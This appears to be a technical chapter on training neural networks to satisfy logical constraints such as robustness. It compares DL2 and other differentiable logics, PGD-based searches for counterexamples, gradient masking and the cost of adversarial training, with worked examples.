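The two-input classifier has weights $(2, -1)$ and a clean margin of 0.5 at $(0.5, 0.2)$, so its worst margin is $0.5 - 3\varepsilon$. The worst input is the corner of the square where the first coordinate is as small as possible and the second as large as possible:

| ε | Worst input | Worst margin | Largest violation of $m(z) \ge 0$ |
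|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (0.4, 0.3) | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.2 | (0.3, 0.4) | −0.1 | 0.1 |

The formula proves that the property holds throughout the ball for every ε up to 1/6.

To get the worst-case objective, we repeat the calculation for each training example and average the results. Suppose there are two more positive examples, (0.6, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.3), with clean margins of 0.8 and 0.2. At ε = 0.2, the worst margins for the three examples are −0.1, 0.2 and −0.4, so the largest violations are 0.1, 0 and 0.4. The objective is their average, about 0.17, while the share of examples with a counterexample is two thirds.

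### Which input counts as the worst

In DL2, Fischer and colleagues search for counterexamples by minimising $L(\neg\varphi)$, the loss for the statement that the property fails, rather than by maximising $L(\varphi)$. Either search, if perfect, finds a counterexample whenever one exists, but the two may find different ones because $L(\neg\varphi)$ is zero at every counterexample. In the ball of radius 0.2 around (0.5, 0.2), it is zero both at the corner with margin −0.1 and at inputs with margin −0.01, so the search may stop at a violation of 0.01 when the largest is 0.1. The average that DL2 then reduces is never larger than the worst-case objective and can be much smaller. Flinkow and colleagues write the maximum of the logical loss directly into their objective, alongside a prediction loss.

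The DL2 loss also depends on where the ball appears in the requirement. Fischer and colleagues first write it as a condition inside the formula: for all $z$, if $z$ is within ε of $x$, then the network has the property at $z$. This is logically the same as requiring the property for all $z$ in the ball, but DL2 turns the "if" into an "or" and translates that as a product, so the violation at distance $d$ from the example is multiplied by $\varepsilon - d$. For the two-input classifier at ε = 0.2, the worst violation at distance $d$ is $3d - 0.5$ once $d$ exceeds 1/6. Apart from a jump at the surface of the ball, where $d = \varepsilon$, the product $(0.2 - d)(3d - 0.5)$ is never larger than about 0.0008, far below the true maximum violation of 0.1. Putting the ball in the quantifier, as in the derivation above, avoids the problem.

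If the loss isn't zero wherever the property holds, even a perfect search for its maximum can miss a counterexample. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, show this for the cross-entropy loss. Here is a version of their example with ten classes and two inputs in the ball:

| Input | Probability of the true class | Highest probability of another class | Prediction | Cross-entropy loss |
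|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.11 | 0.10 | correct | 2.21 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.51 | wrong | 0.71 |

A search for the largest cross-entropy returns A, although only B is a counterexample. Searching instead for the largest DL2 violation returns B, because the violation is positive at B and zero at A.

Robey and colleagues recommend different functions for the search and for training. The search should maximise the amount by which the highest wrong logit exceeds the true logit. Leaving ties aside, the maximum over the ball is positive exactly when a counterexample exists. Training should then reduce a loss that upper-bounds the error at the input the search found. They call this a non-zero-sum game because the attacker and the defender no longer optimise the same quantity.

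### Mean violation and the share of failures

Minimising the mean violation can favour a network that fails more often. Suppose we compare two networks on ten examples. The first breaks the property by 0.1 near every example, so its mean violation is 0.1. The second breaks it by 5 near one example and satisfies it near the rest, so its mean violation is 0.5. The first network therefore scores better on the worst-case objective but worse on the original probability.

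A small mean does limit how often *large* violations occur. Let $V(x)$ be the largest violation in the ball around $x$. Markov's inequality states that for every positive number $t$,

$$\Pr[V(x) \ge t] \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[V(x)]}{t}.$$

The mean violation limits the share of examples with large violations, because examples with a violation of at least $t$ contribute at least $t$ times their share to the mean. If the mean is 0.1, at most 10% of examples can have a violation of 1 or more, and at most 20% can have a violation of 0.5 or more. All of them can have a violation of 0.1 or more, as happens when the network fails by 0.1 on every example. The mean doesn't usefully limit the share of examples with *any* violation, because every example could fail by a tiny amount.

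Requiring a safety margin provides such a limit. Suppose we train for $m(z) \ge \delta$, with a positive δ, instead of the original requirement $m(z) \ge 0$. The new loss is $\max(\delta - m(z), 0)$, which is larger than δ wherever the original requirement fails. The share of examples with a counterexample to the original requirement is then at most the mean loss divided by δ. With δ = 0.5 and a mean loss of 0.05, it is at most 10%. However, the loss is now positive for some networks that already satisfy the original requirement, so training keeps changing them.

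Cross-entropy has a similar built-in gap. If a prediction is wrong, the true class has a probability of at most one half, so the loss is at least $\log 2$, or about 0.69. Dividing the mean of the largest cross-entropy losses by $\log 2$ therefore gives an upper bound on the share of examples with a counterexample. Both bounds need the true maximum in each ball. If the search misses the worst input, the mean is too low and the calculated bound may be false.

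Another option is to cap each violation at some value κ, which prevents one example from dominating the mean. With κ = 0.1, the two networks above have means of 0.1 and 0.01, and the network with more failures has the higher mean. But the capped loss is flat above κ, so its gradient is zero for the examples with the largest violations.

With signed measures, a satisfied example can also offset a violation, so an average of zero or less doesn't show that every ball is free of counterexamples. If the largest signed losses in two balls are −1 and 0.5, the average is −0.25 even though the property fails near the second example. Flinkow and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proved bound linking the value of their logical loss to satisfaction of the property.

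### Random noise

A simpler objective replaces the maximum in each ball with an average over random points. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) describe this as a standard form of data augmentation, which means training on randomly altered copies of the examples. Averaging requires no search for the worst point, but it gives rare counterexamples very little weight.

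For the two-input classifier, the counterexamples in the ball of radius 0.2 around (0.5, 0.2) form a triangle in one corner that covers 1/64 of the square, or about 1.6%. The largest violation is 0.1, but the average over the square is only about 0.0005.

Even so, the average and the maximum are zero for the same networks if the loss is continuous and the noise covers the whole ball. A continuous loss that is positive at one point is also positive nearby, which makes the average positive. The two objectives differ in how strongly they penalise networks that still have counterexamples.

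Two families of objectives lie between the average and the maximum. For a random change δ and violation $v(\delta)$ at $x + \delta$, they are

$$\left(\mathbb{E}_\delta\left[v(\delta)^q\right]\right)^{1/q} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{1}{t} \log \mathbb{E}_\delta\left[e^{t\,v(\delta)}\right].$$

The first equals the average at $q = 1$, and the second approaches it as $t$ goes to 0. For a continuous loss, both approach the maximum as $q$ or $t$ grows. Robey and colleagues object that the first is hard to compute during training and that the second has unstable gradients at large $t$. They also point out that neither $q$ nor $t$ has a clear relation to how robust the network becomes.

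### Requiring the property for most of the ball

Their alternative is to ignore a chosen share ρ of the ball. The objective uses a quantile of the loss, the smallest number $u$ such that the loss exceeds $u$ on at most a share ρ of the ball. For the two-input classifier with ε = 0.2, the quantile is 0.02 at ρ = 0.01 and zero at ρ = 0.02, because the counterexamples cover only 1.6% of the square. The objective now requires the property only for most inputs in the ball, so a network can have a quantile loss of zero and still have counterexamples.

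Robey and colleagues give a theoretical reason to accept this change. They study linear classifiers for two classes with bell-shaped distributions, where the inputs are perturbed within an l2 ball. For any fixed ρ above 0 and up to 1/2, the extra error from requiring robustness shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$ as the number of input features $d$ grows. At ρ = 0, the extra error doesn't vanish. As in the earlier sum over 784 pixels, random perturbations mostly cancel out, while deliberate ones add up.

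Quantiles are hard to optimise, so the training algorithm uses an upper bound, the average loss over the worst share ρ of the ball. This is the conditional value at risk, a measure borrowed from finance. It equals

$$\min_\alpha \left(\alpha + \frac{\mathbb{E}_\delta\left[\max(v(\delta) - \alpha, 0)\right]}{\rho}\right).$$

The minimisation is over a single number α and is convex, so it has no false minima even if the network is complicated. For the two-input classifier, the bound is about 0.047 at ρ = 0.01 and 0.026 at ρ = 0.02. Unlike the quantile, the bound stays positive when the counterexamples cover less than ρ of the ball.

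Robey and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images in ten classes, with ε = 8/255. The table gives the percentage of test images that met each condition:

| Training method | Correct on the unaltered image | Correct on at least 99% of the ball | Correct under a PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38 | 79.17 | 1.25 |
| Random noise | 94.21 | 79.19 | 1.08 |
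| Adversarial, with PGD | 84.38 | 82.32 | 47.07 |
| Quantile-based | 93.82 | 88.55 | 0.71 |

The quantile-based method did best on random changes and lost little accuracy on unaltered images, but the attack defeated it on more than 99% of images. It is therefore reasonable for chance faults such as sensor noise, but offers almost no protection against someone looking for a counterexample. Adversarial training was about ten percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than ordinary training. It also improved the result on random changes by about three points, although it is not designed to. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark for robustness to random changes, describes such gains as a frequent by-product of adversarial training.

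### One change for every example

The worst-case objective allows a different change for each example. Some attackers can't adapt to each image, such as someone who puts a semi-transparent sticker on a camera lens. Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018), in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, therefore consider an objective with the maximum outside the average:

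$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[L(\varphi_\theta)(x + \delta)\right]$$

They prove that this value is never larger than the expected value of the separate maxima, because an attacker who can choose a different change for each example can also choose the same change for all of them.

The largest average violation from a single shared change can be strictly smaller than the average of the maxima. Suppose the two-input classifier has one positive example at (0.5, 0.2), which requires $m(z) \ge 0$, and one negative example at (0.1, 0.4), which requires $m(z) \le 0$, ignoring ties. Their clean margins are 0.5 and −0.5. At ε = 0.2, separate changes can violate each requirement by 0.1, so the average of the maxima is 0.1. But the first change must lower $m$ and the second must raise it, so a single shared change can violate only one requirement, and the average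 violation is at most 0.05.

On a finite training set, the two objectives are still zero for exactly the same networks. The order of two "for all" statements doesn't affect their meaning, so every example withstands every change exactly when every change leaves every example with the property. The objectives can still differ when they aren't zero, because swapping a maximum and an average can change the value.

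Large individual losses are especially a problem when images share one change, because they affect the search as well as the training. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so the search tends to make a few images extremely wrong and leave many others correct. *Universal Adversarial Training* (2018) notes that a single misclassified image can push the average loss to infinity, and proposes a capped loss. Mummadi and colleagues also cap the loss, at $-\log 0.2$, or about 1.61, so lowering the probability of the true class below 0.2 doesn't increase it further. To reduce the computation needed to find one change for all the data, they train with small groups of images that share a change. In their analysis, larger groups give a tighter upper bound on the shared objective.

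### "For all" in formal accounts

DL2's rules cover comparisons and connectives but not quantifiers. Fischer and colleagues add "for all" through the training procedure, and the machine-checked definition of DL2 by Affeldt and colleagues also leaves it out of the syntax. Ślusarz and colleagues include it in the language, treating it as a long "and" for a finite set and using the value near the worst point for an infinite one. Their worst point is a minimum because they reverse the sign of DL2's loss, so that larger values are truer.

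Their definition for infinite sets takes a small neighbourhood of the worst point, integrates the value times the probability density over it, and lets the neighbourhood shrink. Taken literally, this integral goes to zero for any bounded value and density, and zero means "true" in DL2. Dividing by the probability of the neighbourhood fixes the definition and gives the value at the worst point, if the value is continuous there. They used random sampling in their experiments, which is closer to the noise average than to the maximum.

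DL2 is inconsistent because it sums violations over finite sets but takes their maximum over infinite ones. If a property fails by 0.01 at each of 100 points in the ball, the long "and" gives a loss of 1. With 10,000 such points it gives 100, although the largest violation is still 0.01.

The maximum also doesn't fit DL2's "and", which adds losses. In ordinary logic, "for all $z$, φ and ψ" means the same as "for all $z$, φ, and for all $z$, ψ". Ślusarz and colleagues show that, of the logics they compare, only Gödel's keeps this equivalence. For example, the margins of the two-input classifier range from −0.1 to 1.1 in the ball of radius 0.2 around (0.5, 0.2). If we require both $m(z) \ge 0$ and $m(z) \le 1$, each condition fails by at most 0.1, at opposite corners. Searching for the worst violation of the combined property gives a loss of 0.1, while searching for each condition separately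 and adding the results gives 0.2. Both losses are zero for the same networks, but separate searches give a larger loss when a network violates the conditions at different points.

Capucci (2024), in *On Quantifiers for Quantitative Reasoning*, puts averages and maxima on one scale. His truth values run from 0 to infinity, larger values are truer, and taking the reciprocal acts as negation. If we give a violation $v$ the truth value $1/v$, his "for all" of order $p$ is the reciprocal of

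$$\left(\mathbb{E}\left[v^p\right]\right)^{1/p}.$$

This is the power mean from the section on random noise. Order 1 gives the average violation, and as the order grows the result approaches the largest violation, ignoring any set of points with no volume. Ties can form such a set. If the property $m(z) \ne 0$ fails only along a line through the square, DL2's loss has a positive maximum of ξ, but the limit of the power means is zero. Capucci prefers means to sums for quantifiers over a given set because sums depend on how many points the set contains.

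On this scale, the worst-case objective combines a "for all" of infinite order over the inputs in each ball with a "for all" of order 1 over the training examples. Capucci shows that two quantifiers of the same order can change places. Here the orders differ, so moving the maximum outside the average produces a different objective.

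## Searching the ball for a counterexample

For a linear classifier, a formula gives the worst input in the ball. Most networks have no such formula, so the training procedure must search the ball for a counterexample before each weight update. The usual search follows the gradient of a loss with respect to the input. It can miss counterexamples, often because the loss is flat where the search starts.

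### Taking the ball out of the formula

If the distance condition stays inside the formula, it affects the search as well as the size of the loss. A counterexample must then meet two conditions at once: $z$ is within ε of $x$, and the property fails at $z$. For the property $m(z) \ge 0$, the search would have to minimise the sum of their DL2 losses,

$$\max(\|z - x\|_\infty - \varepsilon,\, 0) + \max(m(z),\, 0),$$

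leaving aside the spike at $m(z) = 0$.

Fischer and colleagues explain that such a sum is hard to minimise because its terms have different magnitudes and gradient methods greedily reduce only one of them, a behaviour they credit Carlini and Wagner with reporting in 2017. Pixels differ by at most 1, while logits can easily differ by 10, so the output term tends to dominate and the search leaves the ball.

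This can happen with the two-input classifier. At ε = 0.1, the ball around (0.5, 0.2) contains no counterexample. The lowest margin is 0.2, at the corner (0.4, 0.3), where the distance term is zero and the sum is therefore also 0.2. Moving further out in the same direction lowers the margin by 3 per unit of distance but raises the distance term by only 1. The sum therefore keeps falling until the margin reaches zero at distance 1/6, where the distance term is about 0.07. The search ends there, outside the ball, at a point the requirement doesn't cover.

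Fischer and colleagues avoid this by removing the distance condition from the formula. After every step, the search projects $z$ onto the ball by moving it to the nearest point of the ball. The distance term is then always zero, so only the output term guides the search. For the l-infinity ball, projection clips each coordinate to the range from $x_i - \varepsilon$ to $x_i + \varepsilon$. If pixels must also stay between 0 and 1, the allowed range for each coordinate shrinks, but the set is still a box. *Optimization over Trained Neural Networks* (2025) points out that projection onto a box takes time proportional to the number of inputs. DL2 treats other convex sets the same way if projection onto them is fast, as it is for line segments, l1 balls and l2 balls.

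Outside of training, DL2 can also be used to search for inputs, and the same extraction shortens the loss there. One example query searches for a small colour image that is close to a picture of a deer but that the network labels as a truck. Requiring every pixel to lie between 0 and 255 takes 6,144 comparisons, and extracting them leaves 11 terms in the loss.

### The PGD step

Let $J(z)$ be the quantity that the search tries to increase. Projected gradient descent repeats the step

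$$z \leftarrow \Pi\big(z + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_z J(z))\big), \qquad \Pi(u)_i = \min\big(\max(u_i,\, x_i - \varepsilon),\, x_i + \varepsilon\big).$$

Here α is the step size, and $\mathrm{sign}$ replaces each slope with 1, −1 or 0. To minimise a loss, the search uses the negative of that loss as $J$.

The sign suits the shape of the ball because, if the slopes stayed constant, moving every coordinate by the full α in its favourable direction would raise $J$ the most. The worst input of a linear classifier is a corner for the same reason. Using the sign also keeps the step length independent of the size of the gradient, which can vary enormously between networks.

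The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues takes a single step of size ε from the original example. For a linear classifier with a suitable loss, this step finds the exact worst input. In the two-input example with ε = 0.2, the step moves from (0.5, 0.2) to the corner (0.3, 0.4).

FGSM can fail when the slopes change inside the ball. Consider a network with one input and the margin $m(z) = \lvert z - 0.1 \rvert - 0.05$. Two units of the form $\max(0, \cdot)$ are enough to compute it, because $\lvert u \rvert = \max(0, u) + \max(0, -u)$. The ball of radius 0.2 around 0 runs from −0.2 to 0.2, and the margin is negative between 0.05 and 0.15. At 0 the margin falls to the right, so FGSM moves straight to 0.2, where the margin is 0.05, the same as at 0. PGD with a step size of 0.04 moves to 0.04 and then to 0.08, where the margin is −0.03, so it finds a counterexample in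 two steps.

*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) says that FGSM takes little compute but is prone to underestimating the worst case. It also recounts Mądry and colleagues' argument for PGD. They started the search from many random points and found that it repeatedly ended at similarly high losses, which suggested that PGD comes close to the worst case that any gradient-based method can find. Their evidence doesn't rule out a small region of worse inputs that no gradient path reaches.

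### Minimising L(¬φ) or maximising L(φ)

The literature on differentiable logics uses two losses to guide PGD. Fischer and colleagues minimise $L(\neg\varphi)$. Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2024), in *Comparing differentiable logics for learning with logical constraints*, instead maximise $L(\varphi)$, although they present their procedure as following DL2. Affeldt and colleagues likewise describe Fischer and colleagues' method as a search for the input with the largest loss.

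With DL2's losses, making φ as false as possible is a different search from making ¬φ as true as possible, because $L(\varphi)$ is flat wherever the property holds and $L(\neg\varphi)$ is flat wherever it fails. With truth values of 0 and 1, the two searches are the same.

The table follows PGD as it minimises $L(\neg\varphi)$ for the two-input classifier, with φ the property $m(z) \ge 0$, ε = 0.2 and a step size of 0.05:

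| Steps | Point | Margin | $L(\neg\varphi)$ | $L(\varphi)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.50, 0.20) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | (0.45, 0.25) | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 2 | (0.40, 0.30) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 3 | (0.35, 0.35) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 4 | (0.30, 0.40) | −0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |

A search that maximises $L(\varphi)$ can't take the first of these steps. At (0.5, 0.2) the loss and both its slopes are zero, so PGD stays where it is, whatever its step size. Random starts help only if one lands on a counterexample. The counterexamples cover 1/64 of this square, so 30 random starts have about a 38% chance of hitting one. For an image with hundreds of pixels the chance is usually far smaller, because random changes to the pixels mostly cancel out.

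Minimising $L(\neg\varphi)$ moves reliably towards a violation but can stop before the worst one. In the table, it reached the worst corner only because the fourth step happened to end there. With a step size of 0.03, it stops after six steps at (0.32, 0.38), where the margin is −0.04.

Requiring a safety margin doesn't fully solve the problem of the flat $L(\varphi)$. If the property is $m(z) \ge \delta$, the loss $\max(\delta - m(z), 0)$ has a slope only where the margin is below δ. With δ = 0.6, the search from (0.5, 0.2) starts at a loss of 0.1 and reaches the corner, but with δ = 0.4 the loss at that point is zero and the search can't move. Successful training makes this worse because it raises the margins of the training examples above δ, so more searches start where the loss is flat.

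Compound properties add a numerical difficulty to $L(\neg\varphi)$. The negation of "the predicted class is $y$" has one alternative for each other class, joined by "or", so DL2 multiplies their losses. If $m_j$ is the lead of $y$ over class $j$ and all the leads are positive, then

$$L(\neg\varphi) = \prod_j m_j, \qquad \nabla L(\neg\varphi) = L(\neg\varphi) \sum_j \frac{\nabla m_j}{m_j}.$$

The class with the smallest lead has the most influence on the direction, which is sensible for an attack. But with 100 classes the product has 99 factors. If each lead is 10, the product is $10^{99}$, which is too large for 32-bit floating-point arithmetic. If each lead is 0.3, the product is about $10^{-52}$, which rounds to zero, and the slopes become zero too. Minimising the sum of the logarithms of the leads gives the same direction and avoids both problems.

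### Signed losses

A signed loss has a slope on both sides of the boundary between satisfaction and violation. For the two-input classifier, this loss is $-m(z)$. It starts at −0.5, and its slopes are −2 and 1 everywhere, so PGD can leave the starting point. The slopes also don't vanish at the first violation, so PGD with a step size of 0.03 continues past (0.32, 0.38) until clipping stops it at the corner (0.3, 0.4). The search that Robey and colleagues recommend for ordinary classification, which maximises the largest wrong logit minus the true logit, works for the same reason.

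Flinkow and colleagues measured how much the choice of loss matters when they tested QLL, their signed logic. They trained small networks with several logics, each time maximising the logic's own loss over the ball. They then attacked every network with that same loss and again with QLL's loss. The table gives the average constraint security over five training runs, in per cent:

| Property | Data | Logic used in training | Attack with that logic's loss | Attack with QLL's loss |
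|---|---|---|---|---|
| True logit at least 0.7 | MNIST | DL2 | 100.0 | 62.7 |
| True logit at least 0.6 | Fashion-MNIST | DL2 | 100.0 | 39.4 |
| No confusion of clothing with footwear | Fashion-MNIST | DL2 | 99.8 | 61.8 |
| True logit is the largest | MNIST | DL2 | 70.4 | 23.1 |
| True logit is the largest | MNIST | Gödel | 94.7 | 0.3 |
| True logit is the largest | MNIST | Product | 94.3 | 0.3 |

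(Fashion-MNIST is a collection of small images of clothes, shoes and bags in the same format as MNIST.)

The top two rows are the most informative because their property is a single comparison. DL2 and QLL translate it identically, except that DL2 replaces negative values with zero. This cut-off alone hid counterexamples near more than a third of the MNIST images and more than half of the Fashion-MNIST images. Networks trained with QLL on the same two properties kept 100% security under the attack with QLL's loss. The DL2 results in these two rows have standard deviations of 16 to 20 percentage points between training runs, but the drops are larger.

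The experiment discredits maximising a loss that stops at zero, but it doesn't count against DL2 as Fischer and colleagues designed it. Their search minimises $L(\neg\varphi)$, which has a slope at exactly the points where $L(\varphi)$ is flat. The fuzzy logics have the same flat region, and the networks that looked safest under their own attack had counterexamples near almost every image.

QLL's "or" can count a narrow violation as satisfied, so it is safer to use the loss only to guide the search, then test the resulting point against the original true-or-false property.

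### Step size, restarts and AutoPGD

Even a loss with useful gradients can have several peaks in the ball, and PGD climbs whichever one its starting point leads to. Every local maximum of a concave function is also a global maximum, but a neural network's violation of a property is rarely concave. A network built from weighted sums and $\max(0, x)$ divides the input space into regions, and the gradient of its output is constant within each region. The gradient at a point therefore doesn't show how the output changes beyond that region. *Optimization over Trained Neural Networks* deals with this by adding perturbations to projected gradient ascent.

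Random restarts are the common remedy. If a share $q$ of starting points leads to a counterexample, $R$ independent starts all miss it with probability $(1-q)^R$. With $q$ = 5%, 20 starts miss about 36% of the time and 80 starts about 1.7%. But nobody knows $q$ in advance. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) includes SoundnessBench, a set of test problems in which every network has a counterexample and some of the counterexamples are deliberately hard for PGD to find. It is meant to expose faulty verifiers, since any program that reports a proof on one of these problems probably has a bug.

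The step size $\alpha$ and the number of steps $K$ have to suit the size of the ball. A search that starts at one side needs $K\alpha \ge 2\varepsilon$ to reach the other. Steps that are too large can jump over the counterexamples. In the one-input example with margin $\lvert z - 0.1 \rvert - 0.05$, PGD starting at 0 with a step size of 0.2 alternates between 0 and 0.2. Both points satisfy the property, so extra steps don't help. With a step size of 0.04, PGD finds a counterexample but then alternates between 0.08 and 0.12 and never reaches the worst input at 0.1.

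*Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) notes that a strong PGD attack may need thousands of steps to estimate robustness accurately. When the step size is fixed and each step depends only on the current point, a search that returns to an earlier point will repeat the same path. The paper uses this fact to end many searches early without weakening the attack.

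AutoPGD, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, changes the step size during the search. According to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), it starts with a step size of 2ε and uses momentum, which carries over part of the previous movement. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size and restarts from the best point so far if, for example, neither the step size nor the best value has changed since the previous checkpoint.

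Without momentum, the search in the one-input example starts with a step size of 0.4 and jumps between the two ends of the ball. After the step size is halved to 0.2, the search alternates between 0 and 0.2. After it is halved again to 0.1, the next step from 0 lands on the worst input.

AutoPGD is convenient for comparing logics because the user only has to choose the number of steps and restarts. Flinkow and colleagues used 20 to 40 steps and 3 to 70 restarts in their 2024 comparison, and doubled the number of steps for testing. But no step size helps where the loss is flat, because any multiple of a zero gradient is zero. The QLL experiments used AutoPGD throughout, and its attacks with DL2's loss still missed the counterexamples in the table above.

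### How a weak search makes a network look robust

Gradient masking occurs when a network has counterexamples but its gradients don't lead an attack to them. The measured robustness is then too high. Causes include a flat logical loss and rounding errors.

Rounding can distort the gradient of cross-entropy when a network is very confident. Suppose there are two classes and the true logit is ahead by 20. The slope of the loss is about $-2 \times 10^{-9}$ in the true logit and $+2 \times 10^{-9}$ in the wrong one. The slope in the true logit is $p_y - 1$, and 32-bit numbers just below 1 are about $6 \times 10^{-8}$ apart, so a computer can round $p_y$ to exactly 1 and this slope to 0, while the slope in the wrong logit remains nonzero. The search then ignores each pixel's effect on the true logit, and many of the gradient signs it uses may be wrong. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors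 in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) studies such errors as a cause of overestimated robustness. The difference between the two logits avoids them because its slopes are 1 and −1 at any level of confidence. Fischer and colleagues also use logits instead of probabilities in DL2's queries about the predicted class, to prevent numerical problems.

One test for masking is to make the ball so large that every image has a counterexample. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), which examines image classifiers for counting votes, applied this test with ε = 255/255, so the attacker could replace the image with any other and robustness should have been 0%. One network still had 16% measured robustness against a momentum-based attack with cross-entropy. PGD and AutoPGD had the same problem on that type of network, so using several similar attacks would not have revealed the problem.

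*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes two other checks. First, more steps should make an attack stronger, so 100 steps of PGD should leave fewer examples intact than 20. Second, an attack that uses gradients should normally beat one that only observes the outputs. If the attack without gradients does better, the gradients are probably misleading. The paper's defence passed both checks, which is consistent with real robustness but doesn't prove it.

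The second check usually uses AutoAttack, a standard collection of four attacks. Two are versions of AutoPGD, one with cross-entropy and one with a loss that compares logits. The third, FAB, also uses gradients, while the fourth, Square Attack, uses only the model's outputs. All four search for misclassifications, so testing another property requires replacing their losses with a measure of that property's violation.

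### What the search costs

Each PGD step has to compute the network's output and then its slopes with respect to the input, which is about as much work as an ordinary weight update. A search with $K$ steps should therefore make training roughly $K + 1$ times as expensive. The appendix of the DL2 paper gives the average number of seconds per epoch, which is one pass through the training data:

| Property | Data | PGD steps | Ordinary training | With DL2 | Ratio |
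|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | MNIST | 50 | 14.23 | 866.19 | 61 |
| Robustness | Fashion-MNIST | 50 | 13.9 | 533.41 | 38 |
| Robustness | CIFAR-10 | 7 | 40.78 | 418.62 | 10 |
| Lipschitz | MNIST | 50 | 12.2 | 67.79 | 5.6 |
| Lipschitz | CIFAR-10 | 5 | 40.02 | 287.64 | 7.2 |

The Lipschitz property limits how fast the output may change between two inputs. Going by the first row, the 200 epochs that Fischer and colleagues ran would take about two days instead of 47 minutes.

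The main text of the DL2 paper reports that training takes roughly ten times as long and attributes this to slow projections. That factor fits CIFAR-10, but the factor for robustness on MNIST is about six times as large. Projecting by clipping is one of the fastest operations in the procedure, so the repeated passes through the network are a more likely explanation for the robustness rows. Those passes don't explain why the Lipschitz property needed so little time on MNIST with the same 50 steps. Properties that refer only to the training examples need no search, and they roughly doubled the time per epoch.

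Restarts multiply the amount of computation again. In their 2025 library for training with logical properties, Flinkow and colleagues used 20 steps and 30 restarts on MNIST, or 600 gradient computations for each search. For a small network that controls a gliding drone, they used 50 steps and 80 restarts, or 4,000 gradient computations. A graphics processor can run many restarts at once, which saves time but not computation. Searches this thorough are practical for small networks, but large ones are usually trained with weaker searches.

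### Other ways to search for logical violations

Some recent work translates the property into a form that existing attacks can handle. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) trains a network on data from a physical system, then looks for inputs that make the network violate a requirement. It uses the tool DNNF, which converts the requirement into an equivalent set of local robustness problems. FGSM, PGD and similar attacks can then search for violations without a new logical loss.

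*Attack logics, not outputs* (2025) proposes starting the search inside the network. It considers rules about recognisable features, such as "a red octagonal sign is a stop sign". A counterexample must have all the features in the condition and lack the conclusion. The method works backwards from these requirements to a region of hidden-layer values that every counterexample must fall within. Finding this region should be faster than searching among images, but the method must still find an image whose hidden values lie inside it. The speed gain is only predicted, as the proposal has not yet been tested in experiments.

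*SMiLE* (Francobaldi, Lombardi and Lodi, 2025) replaces gradient steps with a constrained optimisation problem whose solution is the largest violation. Solving this problem for a large network would take too long, so *SMiLE* changes the network. Two small auxiliary models compute a lower and an upper limit for each hidden value near the output, and the network clips the hidden values to these limits. The search can then ignore the large part of the network that computes these values and consider all hidden values between the limits. If it proves that none of them violates the property, the full network can't violate it either, a guarantee that PGD never gives. However, the search may find a violation at hidden values that the network never produces, and training then corrects a fault that doesn't exist.

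## Changing the weights to remove the counterexample

After the search finds a counterexample, training holds that input fixed and changes the weights to reduce the violation there. The new weights may have a different worst input, so a smaller violation at one point doesn't guarantee a smaller worst violation over the ball. Whether an update reduces the worst violation depends on how many inputs are equally bad and how close the search came to them.

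### DL2's training loop

Before training starts, DL2 splits a requirement into a convex set, such as the ball, and the property that must hold inside it. Fischer and colleagues then repeat three steps:

1. Draw a small batch of training examples.
2. With the weights fixed, use PGD to search the ball around each example $x$ for an input $z^*$ that makes $L(\neg\varphi)$ as small as possible.
3. With these inputs fixed, take a gradient step on the weights to reduce the average of $L(\varphi)$ at $z^*$.

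If the property holds at $z^*$, its loss is zero and its slopes usually are too, in which case the example doesn't affect the update. The distance condition has to be left out of the third step too, because it would shrink the violation. Fischer and colleagues update the weights with Adam, a version of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight.

A plain gradient step is enough for the two-input classifier. With ε = 0.2, the search around (0.5, 0.2) found the counterexample (0.3, 0.4), where the margin is −0.1 and the violation loss is therefore 0.1. The slopes of this loss are −0.3 for $w_1$, −0.4 for $w_2$ and −1 for $b$. A step of size 0.1 gives

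$$w = (2 + 0.03,\; -1 + 0.04) = (2.03,\; -0.96), \qquad b = -0.3 + 0.1 = -0.2.$$

| Quantity | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Margin at the training example (0.5, 0.2) | 0.5 | 0.623 |
| Margin at the counterexample (0.3, 0.4) | −0.1 | 0.025 |
| Lowest margin in the ball around (0.5, 0.2) | −0.1 | 0.025 |
| Highest margin in the ball around (0.1, 0.4) | 0.1 | 0.217 |

The corner (0.3, 0.4) is still the worst input because neither weight has changed sign. The property therefore holds throughout this ball after one step.

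Most of the improvement, 0.1 out of 0.125, comes from the change in $b$, which raises the margin everywhere. If (0.1, 0.4) is a negative example that requires $m(z) \le 0$, the step more than doubles its largest violation, as the last row of the table shows.

Putting both examples in one batch prevents this. Their slopes for $w_1$ and $b$ cancel, so the step changes only $w_2$, from −1 to −0.99. The two violations become 0.096 and 0.102. Their average, which training is supposed to reduce, falls from 0.1 to 0.099, although progress is much slower.

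### Danskin's theorem

The update ignores the fact that $z^*$ depends on the weights. A theorem that John Danskin published in the 1960s explains why this can be correct. Let $v(\theta, z)$ be the violation at input $z$ with weights θ, and let

$$F(\theta) = \max_{z \in B} v(\theta, z)$$

be the worst violation in a ball $B$. Suppose that $v$ is continuous and differentiable in θ, and that its gradient changes continuously with both θ and $z$. If $Z^*(\theta)$ is the set of all worst inputs, the slope of $F$ in a direction $d$ is

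$$D_d F(\theta) = \max_{z \in Z^*(\theta)} \; d \cdot \nabla_\theta v(\theta, z).$$

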